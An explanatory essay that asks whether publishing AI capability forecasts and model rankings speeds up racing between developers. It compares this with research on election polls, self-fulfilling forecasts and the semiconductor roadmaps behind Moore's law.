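# Does Publishing AI Capability Forecasts and Rankings Speed Up Racing? Lessons from Election Polls and Poll Blackouts

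## What gets published, what racing means, and how election polls compare

Research groups, forecasting platforms and AI companies regularly publish estimates of what AI systems can do now and what they will be able to do later. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete with one another and read these estimates, so a published estimate might change the competition it describes. Election polls raise a similar worry because a poll published a week before the vote may change how people vote, or whether they vote at all. Many countries restrict polls shortly before an election.

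An evaluator might find that a new model can do software work that takes a skilled person a week, well beyond what outsiders expected. Governments could use that result, but so could the developer's rivals, who may conclude that they have fallen behind and start their next training run earlier or cut a month of safety testing. The evaluator has to decide whether to publish immediately, wait, or tell only a few people.

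Some people who measure AI capabilities worry about publishing their results. METR, which tests AI models and aims to inform the public about their capabilities and risks, is best known for a graph of "time horizons", the length of task that successive models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. The essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), whose author built one of the tasks in METR's test suite, argues that the graph has helped to cause the progress it records, and the author is now "less proud" of having contributed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hesitated before releasing internal measurements of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

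### Four kinds of publication

A capability forecast is a published estimate of what AI systems will be able to do and by when. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects many of them from Metaculus and Manifold, two platforms where people make and revise predictions. In June 2026 it put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what a skilled person can, at 32% before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035.

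A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by test scores or user votes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, runs something similar, a searchable collection of results from many tests where anyone can look up the leading models.

Other publications cover a single model or developer, such as METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Outside evaluators produce these assessments, usually with some access granted by the developer, and need not mention any competitor.

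Developers also release figures about themselves. Pachocki released data on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training (lower is better; perplexity is the same measure on another scale). Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. Both men said they were publishing to help the industry slow down, so developers' figures may not always be advertising.

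Other people can turn a result of one of these kinds into another, and the publisher doesn't control whether they do. OpenAI's post gave loss figures for 13 models. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used these figures, which a developer had published about itself, to estimate the pace of progress. It fitted two straight lines to the points and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025 (about 0.156 a year against 0.022). METR's graph has been reused in a similar way. It shows evaluations of individual models, and METR's staff chose not to colour the points by company or to publish a leaderboard. But *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* recounts that in January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia extended the trend to predict agents that reliably do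 a day's expert work by 2028 and a year's by 2034. They presented it as the one exponential curve to bet on.

The distinction between forecasts of arrival and rankings matters most for the question of racing. A developer learns how near AGI is from a forecast of arrival, and who is close to building it first from a ranking. The 55% figure for AGI before 2030 could be right whether one company is far ahead or five are level, and three companies could be nearly tied on a leaderboard whether AGI arrives next year or in 2045.

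The two pieces of news should also provoke different reactions. If AGI looks nearer than people thought, every developer has some reason to invest sooner, wherever it stands. The reaction to news about rank depends on the developer's own position. A company that learns it is slightly behind may hurry, one that is comfortably ahead may feel able to take more care, and one that is hopelessly behind may give up. *Information in risky technology races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, presents one of several formal models of the problem and starts from this ambiguity. If rivals can see each other's capabilities, nobody wrongly believes that they are behind, but rivals who learn that they are close may cut corners for a small edge.

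Some forecasts are about rank. AI Digest's list also gives a 23% chance that China achieves AGI first and a 72% chance that a new lab builds a top-performing model. These are the closest AI equivalent to election forecasts. Most of the list is about dates, which election forecasts don't need to predict because everybody knows when the vote will be.

### What racing means

Racing here means developers move faster, or spend less on safety, because they fear a rival will get ahead. A company that trains its next model early because chips became cheaper isn't racing in this sense.

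Racing means greater speed or less safety effort at a given speed, and either can happen without the other. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) illustrates greater speed with a competitor that sees a rival's announcement and either keeps to its planned research schedule or accelerates by bringing forward a training run or by moving computing power and engineers to an immediate push. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes reduced safety effort, saying that developers respond to a competitor's breakthrough with quick releases of their own and often cut short the safety evaluations they had planned.

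A company could speed up without cutting safety effort by hiring more people and releasing two months early with every test completed. It could also keep its release date but move half of its safety staff to product work. Greater speed leaves governments and outside researchers less time to prepare for each new level of capability, even if every model is as well tested as the last. Less safety effort makes each model riskier, even if it arrives on schedule. It also helps to separate the two because outsiders can see release dates but little of what a company spends on safety or which tests it dropped. Evidence about speed will therefore be easier to find, but a finding that publication did not change release dates would not show whether it reduced safety effort.

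In practice the two often go together, since skipping safety work is one way to go faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a safety-performance tradeoff. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants faced this tradeoff, choosing between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

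The evidence of racing is that players responded to their opponents. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with roughly 1.8 times the odds in the fullest analysis. Choosing Unsafe was not by itself a sign of racing, because it paid more in any case. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that falling behind makes people less careful. The effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). All of these findings are exploratory, since neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and about players' attitudes to risk, was supported.

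The experiment illustrates what racing looks like, but it does not test the effect of publication. The researchers varied only the size of the risk, not how much players could see of each other.

### From publication to pace

A publication speeds up racing only if it changes what a developer or one of its backers believes, and they then act in a way that makes AI advance faster or with less care. Backers are the investors, customers, recruits and governments that choose which developer to support. A publication can also slow the pace or lead to more safety work, for example if it changes a regulator's mind.

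Each link has to be compared with what would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June, but releases it in April after a rival's score appears in March. If the developer would have moved the release to May anyway because training went well, the publication accounts for one of the two months.

Developers would often know what is in a forecast or ranking even if nobody published it. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) justifies the group's work partly on the ground that, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. If that is right, outsiders learn far more from publication than developers do. This seems less true of rankings, because a company knows its own unreleased models very well but knows hardly anything about its rivals' unreleased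 models, so a rival's position may be news to it. Backers are also mostly outsiders, so a forecast that surprises nobody at OpenAI can still surprise a pension fund.

Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that a rival lab will believe it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs that can share evidence of danger, and finds that this evidence won't be enough to bring about joint action if each suspects the other of exaggerating the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to the model. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which hints at this kind of suspicion. But as Ding points out, a rival that doubts the motive for a warning can still infer from it that the sender has made a technical advance.

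Shortly after that announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives selected users access to its models for cybersecurity work, but the programme had been running since February. Ding concludes that whether Anthropic's disclosure altered OpenAI's release schedule cannot be determined from the public record. Ding also describes a case with clearer evidence of cause. OpenAI has reported that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So at least one leading developer does change its plans quickly on news of a rival's progress. This complicates the case for restricting publication, because OpenAI acted on a rumour that a delay in official publication would not have stopped.

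**Would the pace have changed?** More money or urgency does not speed up progress at once, because chips take time to make, researchers take time to train, and a company already working at full capacity can go little faster. Cutting safety work is quicker, which is one reason to expect safety cuts first. Timing offers a rough check on claims that a publication changed the pace. A reader replying to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* notes that METR's graph came out on 19 March 2025, after the release of every model from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it cannot have influenced any of them. The graph therefore did not create the trend, though it may have helped to sustain or steepen it.

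Racing can also affect what gets published. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, a period in which developers publish little and race hard is weak evidence that secrecy makes racing worse, because the racing may have caused the secrecy.

### The comparison with election polls

Researchers have named the main effects of election polls, which they have studied for much longer than the effects of AI forecasts.

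The bandwagon effect is a shift of support toward an option because people see that it is popular or leading. In the doctoral thesis *The Bandwagon Effect*, Barnfield describes it as the idea that people will vote for candidates or parties because they are popular, which excludes voters who back the leader for other reasons. The underdog effect is the reverse, a shift toward an option because people see that it is behind. In the encyclopedia entry *Underdog Effect*, Schmitt-Beck (2016) calls the evidence for it rather weak. The closeness effect is a change in effort rather than choice. People make more effort, for instance by turning out to vote, because they expect a close result.

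A poll blackout, or poll embargo, is a legal ban on publishing polls for a set period before or during voting. The Carter Center, which monitors elections, lists such restrictions as permissible until voting is complete. Research Live (2023) reported an international study in which 46% of countries limited publication of pre-election polls, some for 30 days or more.

Each of these has a plausible counterpart in AI.

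| In an election | In AI development | What must be true for the match to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Vote choice: which candidate a voter supports | Backers' choice: which developer an investor, customer, recruit or government supports | Backers respond to a developer's standing as such, over and above the quality of its models |
| Turnout: whether a voter makes the effort to vote | Developers' effort: how hard a company pushes, and what it gives up to do so | Developers push harder when they believe the race is close |
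| Poll blackout: a legal ban for a set period | Delayed publication: an evaluator or forecaster holds a result back | Developers and backers cannot easily get the same information elsewhere |

Voters both choose a candidate and decide whether to turn out, whereas in AI, investors and recruits choose which company to back and the companies decide how fast to work. A bandwagon effect would therefore lead to racing only indirectly. Investors and recruits would move to the company at the top of a leaderboard, and the other companies would hurry to win them back, or hurry beforehand because they expected to lose them.

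The effect in the first row is also harder to isolate with leaderboards than with polls. A poll carries little information about whether a candidate would govern well, so a voter who moves toward the leader after seeing one is probably responding to popularity. A leaderboard is meant to measure quality, so a customer who switches to the top-ranked model may simply want the better product, regardless of its popularity.

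The table is therefore a set of hypotheses. Voters differ from companies in ways that limit the comparison, so neither a large nor a small effect of polls on votes would establish whether leaderboards influence investors. The polling research can give a sense of which effects appear when researchers measure them properly, how large they are, and which ones people merely assume. Where it conflicts with direct evidence about developers and their backers, the direct evidence should count for more.

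## How a published forecast can change its own outcome

People can hear a prediction about human affairs and change the outcome by acting on it. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

Merton's main example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it isn't, and depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so within two days the bank becomes insolvent. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but makes people behave in ways that make it true. He saw the same pattern between countries that think war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to cause the war. Racing between AI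 developers could start the same way, if each cut its safety testing because it expected the others to.

Merton also pointed out that the person who predicted the bank's collapse can cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. A forecaster's good track record is therefore no evidence that the forecasts had no influence.

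The opposite case is a self-defeating forecast, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy" and set aside in a footnote. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. Fewer people fall ill, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight. But it may have been right about what would have happened without it, and the error is a sign that it was useful. Someone who publishes a warning about AI may well hope that people respond in a way that proves it wrong.

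Most forecasts that affect their outcomes probably only partly determine them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple formulas for this partial effect. In one, the new chance of an event is a weighted average of the forecast and the original chance, so it moves toward the published figure. If the forecast has a weight of a quarter, an event with a 40% chance and a published forecast of 80% ends up with a 50% chance. In the other, confident forecasts push the chance back toward 50%, as might happen if supporters of a sure winner stayed at home. A candidate with a 90% chance of winning and a published forecast of 90% would end up with about a 64% chance. Measurements are needed to tell whether real polls have either effect.

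### When a published forecast can still come true

If forecasts change outcomes, it may be impossible to publish a correct one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. If a pollster predicts 60% for a candidate who then gets 55%, a published forecast of 55% would not necessarily have been correct, because voters might have responded differently to that figure.

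In 1954 Herbert Simon, and in the same year Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered this worry with a piece of mathematics. Write p for the published figure and r(p) for the outcome that follows once people have seen it. The forecast comes true if

r(p) = p

and mathematicians call any p that satisfies this a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if two conditions hold. The figures must stay within fixed bounds, such as 0% and 100% of the vote, and the outcome must respond continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in the result.

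*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reproduces a drawing Simon used to explain why a published forecast can still be correct. The drawing is a square with the published vote share along the bottom and the actual share up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. If the published share is 0%, the actual share can't be lower, so the curve of outcomes starts on or above the diagonal. If the published share is 100%, the actual share can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published forecast matches the result.

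The theorem guarantees that some forecast will come true, but there may be several, and some may be harmful. Merton's bank survives or fails depending on which outcome everyone expects, so a forecast of either one would have been correct.

### A worked example with dates

The following numbers are invented. Suppose developers expect a certain capability in 15 years and make their plans accordingly, but they are too pessimistic, and on those plans it would arrive in 10. A forecaster has worked this out and is deciding what to publish. Each year by which the published date p is earlier than 15 brings arrival forward by 0.4 years, because developers hurry. So

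r(p) = 10 − 0.4(15 − p) = 4 + 0.4p.

If the forecaster publishes a forecast of 10 years, the capability arrives in 8 years, although the forecast would have been correct if nobody had published it. A published forecast of p years is correct only if p = 4 + 0.4p, which gives about 6.7 years.

Now suppose that an early date leads to restraint, perhaps because governments take fright, and that the effect is equally strong in the other direction. Then

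r(p) = 10 + 0.4(15 − p) = 16 − 0.4p.

Publishing "10" now delays arrival to year 12, and the date that confirms itself is about 11.4.

| Published date (years from now) | Arrival if the forecast makes developers hurry | Arrival if the forecast leads to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (what developers already believe) | 10 | 10 |
| 11.4 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

A forecaster who wants to be proved right should allow for the effect of publication. But in both versions, doing so brings the capability sooner than publishing "10" would have (6.7 years instead of 8, and 11.4 instead of 12), so the aim of being accurate conflicts here with the aim of slowing things down.

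The size of the effect depends on the 0.4, and nobody has measured the real figure. If it were 0.05, publishing "10" would bring arrival forward by only three months and the self-confirming date would be about 9.7, so the forecaster could ignore the effect. The effect also depends on the gap between the published date and the date developers already expect. If they had expected the capability in 10 years from the start, publishing "10" would have given them no new information.

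The real figure would be hard to estimate from forecasters' errors. If capabilities keep arriving earlier than the published dates, the forecasts may have made developers hurry, or the forecasters may simply have been too cautious.

### What happens if the response jumps

Both versions of the example assume that the arrival date shifts smoothly as the forecast changes. Suppose instead that the capability will arrive in year 10 unless a government passes a law delaying it to year 14, and that the government will pass the law only if the published forecast is year 12 or earlier. A forecast of year 10 then leads to arrival in year 14, and a forecast of year 14 leads to arrival in year 10. No published forecast can be correct, because the arrival date jumps from year 14 to year 10 as the forecast passes year 12, without ever equaling the forecast.

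Critics of the 1954 result have focused on this point. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the mathematics has held up against several challenges, but that some critics, such as Henshel in 1995, consider continuous responses socially unrealistic and conclude that the result rarely applies. This objection seems stronger for AI than for elections. Each voter makes a yes-or-no choice, but millions of voters have different tipping points, so their total can move fairly smoothly. Only a handful of developers lead in AI, and a single decision to start a large training run or pass a law could shift the date by a year.

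Another objection is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found this in a model of markets under uncertainty, even when the economy was otherwise well-behaved.

The 1954 proofs also gave forecasters no efficient way to find the self-confirming figure, which in the date example required knowing exactly how developers would react. Perdomo offers a method that needs no continuity, so long as the outcomes are bounded. The forecaster publishes predictions over many rounds and learns from the results a rule that chooses forecasts partly at random. In the example of the law, the forecaster could publish a date just under 12 years half the time and just over 12 the other half. AGI would then arrive in year 14 half the time and year 10 the other half, which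 averages to the forecast 12. Each forecast would still be wrong by about two years. The method also needs many rounds, but AGI will arrive for the first time only once.

### Stability and accuracy

Perdomo's method comes from a branch of machine learning that studies predictions which change what they predict, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers down another road. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) named the field and supplied its central definition. A model is performatively stable if, once people have acted on its predictions, no other model would have fitted the resulting data better. In the date example, the stable forecast is the fixed point. A forecaster who could rerun history, each time publishing the previous run's outcome as the new forecast, would publish 10 and see 8, publish 8 and see 7.2, publish 7.2 and see about 6.9, and eventually settle at 6.7, where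 the forecast matches the outcome.

A stable forecast can still be inaccurate. It is the best available description of the outcome it helped to produce, but that outcome may be very hard to predict, and another forecast might have led to a more predictable one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the least error when each model is measured against the outcomes it would cause.

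Suppose a published 50% chance of success makes funders hedge, and the project then really does have a 50% chance. A published 95% makes them commit, and it then has a 95% chance. Both forecasts are stable and well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the published chances imply. But the average squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test and still have at least as much error as any alternative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) similarly warns that methods that search for stable models in some cases settle on the model with the greatest error.

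Researchers still often aim for stability, partly for practical reasons. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stability is easier to check and that the main methods for reaching it only require retraining a model on new data. Aiming for a low error score instead also raises an ethical problem, because a forecaster who cares only about that score should publish 95% in the example above and so push the funders into committing. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* starts from the principle that experts should not use predictions to manipulate the world. Forecasters of AI capabilities compete for reputations based on their scores, so at least those with enough influence to move money face this temptation. Neither stability nor a low error score reflects whether the capability arrives safely.

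### Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmaps

Moore's law is the closest real case of a published capability forecast that became a shared target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until 1975. In 1975 he changed the rate to about every two years. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of Moore's Law* (Schaller, 1996) credits the forecast with coordinating the whole semiconductor industry and setting its pace of innovation.

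The evidence that Moore's law influenced its own outcome is weak for the early years. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, found that Moore had revised the forecast to suit a changing industry, using inside knowledge of chips a year or two from release. Moore told Mollick, about the 1975 version, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Popular articles by Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, also contributed to the law's reputation for accuracy. In 1977 Noyce reprinted Moore's graph without making clear that it covered only the most complex chips, or that it had no points between 1965 and 1968 because no product in those years came close to the limit.

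Mollick attributes most of the later regularity to competition from Japan. Around 1980, American firms ran into technical problems with a new generation of memory chips. In earlier years the whole generation would have come late, but Japanese firms brought their chips to market on the expected schedule, almost two years ahead of most American rivals. The American delay suggests that a widely known trend was not enough to keep firms on schedule. In Mollick's data on 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, density doubled about every 26 months, and for most of that period the industry did not yet have a national roadmap.

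The roadmaps turned the forecast into an explicit plan. In 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to agree what each of the next five generations of chips would require, up to 2007. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, report that many organisations used the roadmap to plan development and investment. When the industry updated it in 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's law could hold for another 15 years. The organisers could not agree on how much slowing to expect, so they assumed there would be none. The 1994 figures are therefore partly a default and a poor guide to what the participants believed.

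Chip makers had good reason to want a shared schedule, because a company planning a new chip needs other companies to have the right machines and materials ready at the same time. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law and created the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation across an industry on which Intel depended. The ITRS (2001), an international successor to the national roadmaps, described itself as both a prediction of the main trends and guidance for the industry.

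The best evidence that this process changed the pace comes from the mid-1990s. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, describes how SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, set out after 1992 to cut the time between generations from three years to two. It used the roadmap process to identify likely obstacles and coordinate the work. The next generation arrived a year earlier than predicted in the 1994 roadmap, and the 1997 roadmap used the two-year interval.

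This sequence supports the view that coordination sped up the industry, but it counts against the idea that firms simply followed the published dates. The 1994 roadmap still showed a three-year interval while the industry was moving to two, and the published schedule didn't reflect the change until three years later. A public date may have given each firm something to beat, as in the invented example where publishing "10" leads to arrival in 8, but Flamm's account doesn't establish this.

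Other causes also contributed. Flamm says that growing global competition would have made faster introductions a logical response anyway. His price data also suggest a broader cause than the roadmap. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 62% a year between 1995 and 1999, but price trends also improved in every other category he lists, including simple power components that do not depend on the newest manufacturing technology. Some of the people who credit the roadmaps were also involved in them. Spencer ran SEMATECH, and Flamm, as a government official, helped shape the policy of opening it to foreign firms.

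Another view is that the progress would have come regardless. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* points to exponential improvement in solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing, and suggests that even engineers with no contact with the West would have ended up on such a curve. But it also says the pace might depend on the society, and pace is what matters for racing. Shortening chip generations from three years to two is a large change even if the same chips would have come eventually.

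The roadmaps probably helped speed up the industry in the 1990s, mainly because companies used them to plan together. Flamm reports repeated calls to return to a slower cycle, which would have been more profitable, but no firm could easily slow down while its rivals seemed likely to keep up the faster pace.

An outside forecast of AI capabilities lacks most of what made the roadmaps effective. Independent forecasters cannot commit a chip supplier to a delivery date, and developers do not meet to divide up the obstacles. A target date that an AI company announces for itself is closer to a roadmap, since the company can direct staff and money toward meeting it. Outside forecasts might still strengthen the pressure Flamm describes if they convince each developer that its rivals will keep up the current pace.

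## How polls move votes toward leaders or toward those behind

People who support a candidate are more likely than others to expect that candidate to win. This could be a bandwagon effect, in which people come to support whoever they think is ahead. But supporting a candidate can also make people expect a win, since people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions (the false consensus effect) and may expect what they hope for. *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future* (Barnfield and Johns, 2025) found that only people who scored higher on hope had a partisan bias in their expectations of who would win. An ordinary survey, which asks people whom they support and who they think is ahead, can't separate these explanations.

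Comparing polls with later votes doesn't solve the problem either. A good debate performance can raise a party in Monday's poll and win it votes on Tuesday, even among people who never see the poll. Researchers have therefore used experiments that randomly assign which poll each person sees.

### What happens when researchers show people polls

*How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour* (Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) reports a January 2014 experiment that randomly divided 3,011 Danish respondents into five groups. Four groups read an invented newspaper article about a poll, with a graph and comments from a political scientist, and the fifth read nothing. Two of the articles showed the Social Democrats, a governing party then at about 21%, gaining or losing five points. The other two showed the Conservatives, a small opposition party at about 4%, gaining or losing two points. Everyone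 then answered the standard polling question of how they would vote if there were an election tomorrow.

For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to choose the party than people who read about a loss (p < 0.05). With about 600 people in each group, a difference has to be roughly four points for the larger party, or two for the smaller one, to be significant at that level. When the researchers combined the two parties, a reported gain also raised support compared with reading nothing, while a reported loss had no clear effect. The difference between these two effects was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that gains matter more than losses. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, reports no evidence of an underdog effect.

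The articles combined a poll with a political scientist's commentary, so some of the effect may come from the commentary. Voters usually see polls with commentary, which makes the experiment more realistic but less useful for judging the effect of the poll alone. The experiment also measured intentions within minutes of reading, and the effect may have faded by the next day.

A smaller American survey from late 2011 varied the size of the majority. The 234 respondents rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of voting to reduce troop levels in Afghanistan, sign more free trade agreements and use public money to finance elections. The researchers later told them what percentage of Americans supported each policy, using a random figure between 20% and 80%, and asked again. Seeing 80% instead of 20% raised people's own support by about 8 points on average.

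Much of this came from free trade, where the increase was 13.5 points. The estimates for Afghanistan (6.3 points) and election finance (3.5 points) were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Opinions on free trade followed party lines much less closely than opinions on the other two policies, and more people started out near 50. Across all three policies, people with strong initial views moved least.

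Eight points over a range of 60 is roughly 0.14 points of support for each point in the published figure. If voters responded to polls about candidates in the same way, a poll that overstated a candidate's support by ten points would raise that support by 1.4 points, and a later, accurate poll showing the gain would add only about 0.2 more. At that rate, a misleading poll could decide a close election but would not produce a landslide.

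Participants in both of those experiments knew that their answers would change nothing. Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, put money at stake by asking people to vote on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations. Seeing polls beforehand raised votes for the most popular option by 7% on average. These votes came from both the least popular options and those in between, and the effect was consistent across political issues and electoral systems.

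In *The Power of Polls?*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) ran ten experiments in Argentina, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants followed a simulated election campaign, with or without access to polls as randomly assigned, and then voted. The Conversation's *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect how it performs at the election?* (2024) reports that, in what appears to be the same study, people who saw polls were no more likely to support the leading party than those who did not.

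This is strong evidence against a large, universal bandwagon effect, but it doesn't show that Farjam's result was a fluke. A simulated campaign gives people other information about the candidates, which may make a poll matter less.

### Voting after the first results in Brazil

Real elections rarely allow a comparison between voters who know the score and voters who don't. Araújo and Gatto (2022), in *Casting ballots when knowing results*, found such a case in Brazil's 2018 presidential election, when problems with new fingerprint readers caused long queues at some polling stations. Officials began to publish results at 7 pm Brasília time, while some people were still waiting to vote. (A French study of leaked exit polls uses a similar accident, but mainly to study turnout.)

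In the first round, 8,548 of Brazil's roughly 454,000 voting machines were still in use at 7 pm. The first published count had Jair Bolsonaro on 49%, Fernando Haddad on 26% and Ciro Gomes on 12.5%. After adjusting for differences between places, Araújo and Gatto found that Bolsonaro's share was 5.7 points higher on the machines still in use at 7 pm, while Haddad's was 7.4 points lower and Gomes's 2.0 points lower. In the run-off between Bolsonaro and Haddad, just over 1,000 machines stayed open past 7 pm. Bolsonaro was again ahead when the count appeared, and his share was 11.8 points higher on those machines.

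Bolsonaro gained no votes on machines that ran late but closed before 7 pm, and if anything did slightly worse on them. This suggests that waiting in a queue did not itself turn people against established politicians and toward Bolsonaro, who was running as an outsider. The places with late machines had also favoured Haddad's party more than other places did in the 2014 election, so they did not already lean to the right.

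The size of the run-off effect is still hard to believe. The average machine served 323 registered voters, and about 79% of them voted, so 11.8 points is about 30 votes per machine. In most of the country, people could vote after 7 pm only if they had joined the queue by 5 pm. If 60 people were still waiting at a machine at 7 pm, half would have had to switch sides at the last minute between two bitterly opposed candidates. Some unmeasured difference between the late machines and the rest probably accounts for part of the gap.

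Even if the whole effect is real, it may be weak evidence about the effect of polls. These voters had seen official counts of tens of millions of ballots, which are much harder to doubt than a survey of a thousand people.

### Why people follow the leader or help the loser

Voters may follow the leader because they take other people's support as a sign of quality, or because they want to be on the winning side. They may also vote strategically, giving up a preferred candidate who can't win so that they can influence the contest between those who can. Others may support whoever is behind out of sympathy, or to stop one party from becoming too powerful.

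*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) tested these motives against each other in three preregistered studies with 1,424 participants. The largest followed 1,022 Polish adults through the 2019 parliamentary election, in which two parties were well ahead of the rest. A month before the vote, participants stated their voting intention, answered questions about their motives and took a 16-question quiz on Polish politics. After the election, they reported how they had voted.

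People who knew less about politics were more likely to switch from a trailing party to a leading one. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a political quiz (about 19 percentage points) was associated with 39% lower odds of switching this way. The need to belong made no detectable difference to these odds. People who cared more about equality were more likely to switch from a leading party to a trailing one, with 55% higher odds for each standard deviation on that measure. Lammers and colleagues describe both effects as small.

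The result for political knowledge fits the idea that people treat popularity as evidence of quality, since someone who knows little about the parties has more to learn from other people's choices. Low scorers were no more likely than others to move toward trailing parties, so the result doesn't just reflect uninformed voters changing their minds more often. But the study counted all switches, whatever their cause, and a person who knows little about politics might drift toward a large party because its name is familiar, without having seen a poll.

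Lammers and colleagues tried to establish cause in the other two studies, with 202 Americans and 200 people from the EU and the UK. Participants imagined choosing a board member for an organisation and learned that either 90% or 10% of the other voters shared their choice. Half then imagined that they had forgotten some of the details, and half that they had come to think it fair to include both candidates in important decisions. Everyone rated how likely they were to switch, on a scale from 1 to 7.

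| Whom the participant first supported | Americans: forgot details | Americans: thought about fairness | EU and UK: forgot details | EU and UK: thought about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trailing candidate | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| The leading candidate | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

In both samples, forgetful participants were more willing to abandon a trailing candidate than a leading one. Thinking about fairness reversed this among the Americans but only removed the leader's advantage among the Europeans. The fairness instruction comes close to telling people to help the loser, which weakens the evidence for the fairness explanation. All participants received one of the two instructions, so the experiments don't show what people do without one.

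There is little evidence for conformity. Earlier research found that people of lower social class are more inclined to follow a majority when they choose products. If the same is true of voting, polls should influence these voters more. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Unkelbach, John and Vogel, 2022) tested this by combining published polls with survey data from the 55 days before Germany's 2021 election, and found no such difference. However, it found hardly any bandwagon effect overall, so it had little chance of detecting which voters were most prone to one.

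Dahlgaard and colleagues mention that people may also warm to the likely winner in advance to make the result easier to accept. None of the experiments described here, including theirs, isolates this motive.

Strategic voting cannot be the whole explanation. The Brazilian estimates are largest in two-candidate run-offs, where voters have no third candidate to abandon. In Farjam's experiment, the middle options lost votes along with the least popular ones, although people who only wanted to avoid wasting a vote should have moved to the stronger middle options too. Strategy does matter in some elections. Pons and Tricaud found in a study of 22,557 French contests, summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, that rankings led to both strategic choices and bandwagon voting.

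The best-supported explanation for why people follow the leader is that they learn from other people's choices. It also explains why the American respondents moved most on free trade, where many had no firm view. It fits less well with Dahlgaard and colleagues' finding of no difference in the effect between more and less educated Danes, though education is only a rough guide to what someone knows about politics.

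### Being ahead and gaining ground

Barnfield distinguishes a static bandwagon effect, in which people support a party because it is popular, from a dynamic one, in which they support it because it is becoming more popular. Barnfield separates the two because a party can be far ahead but losing support, or far behind but gaining it.

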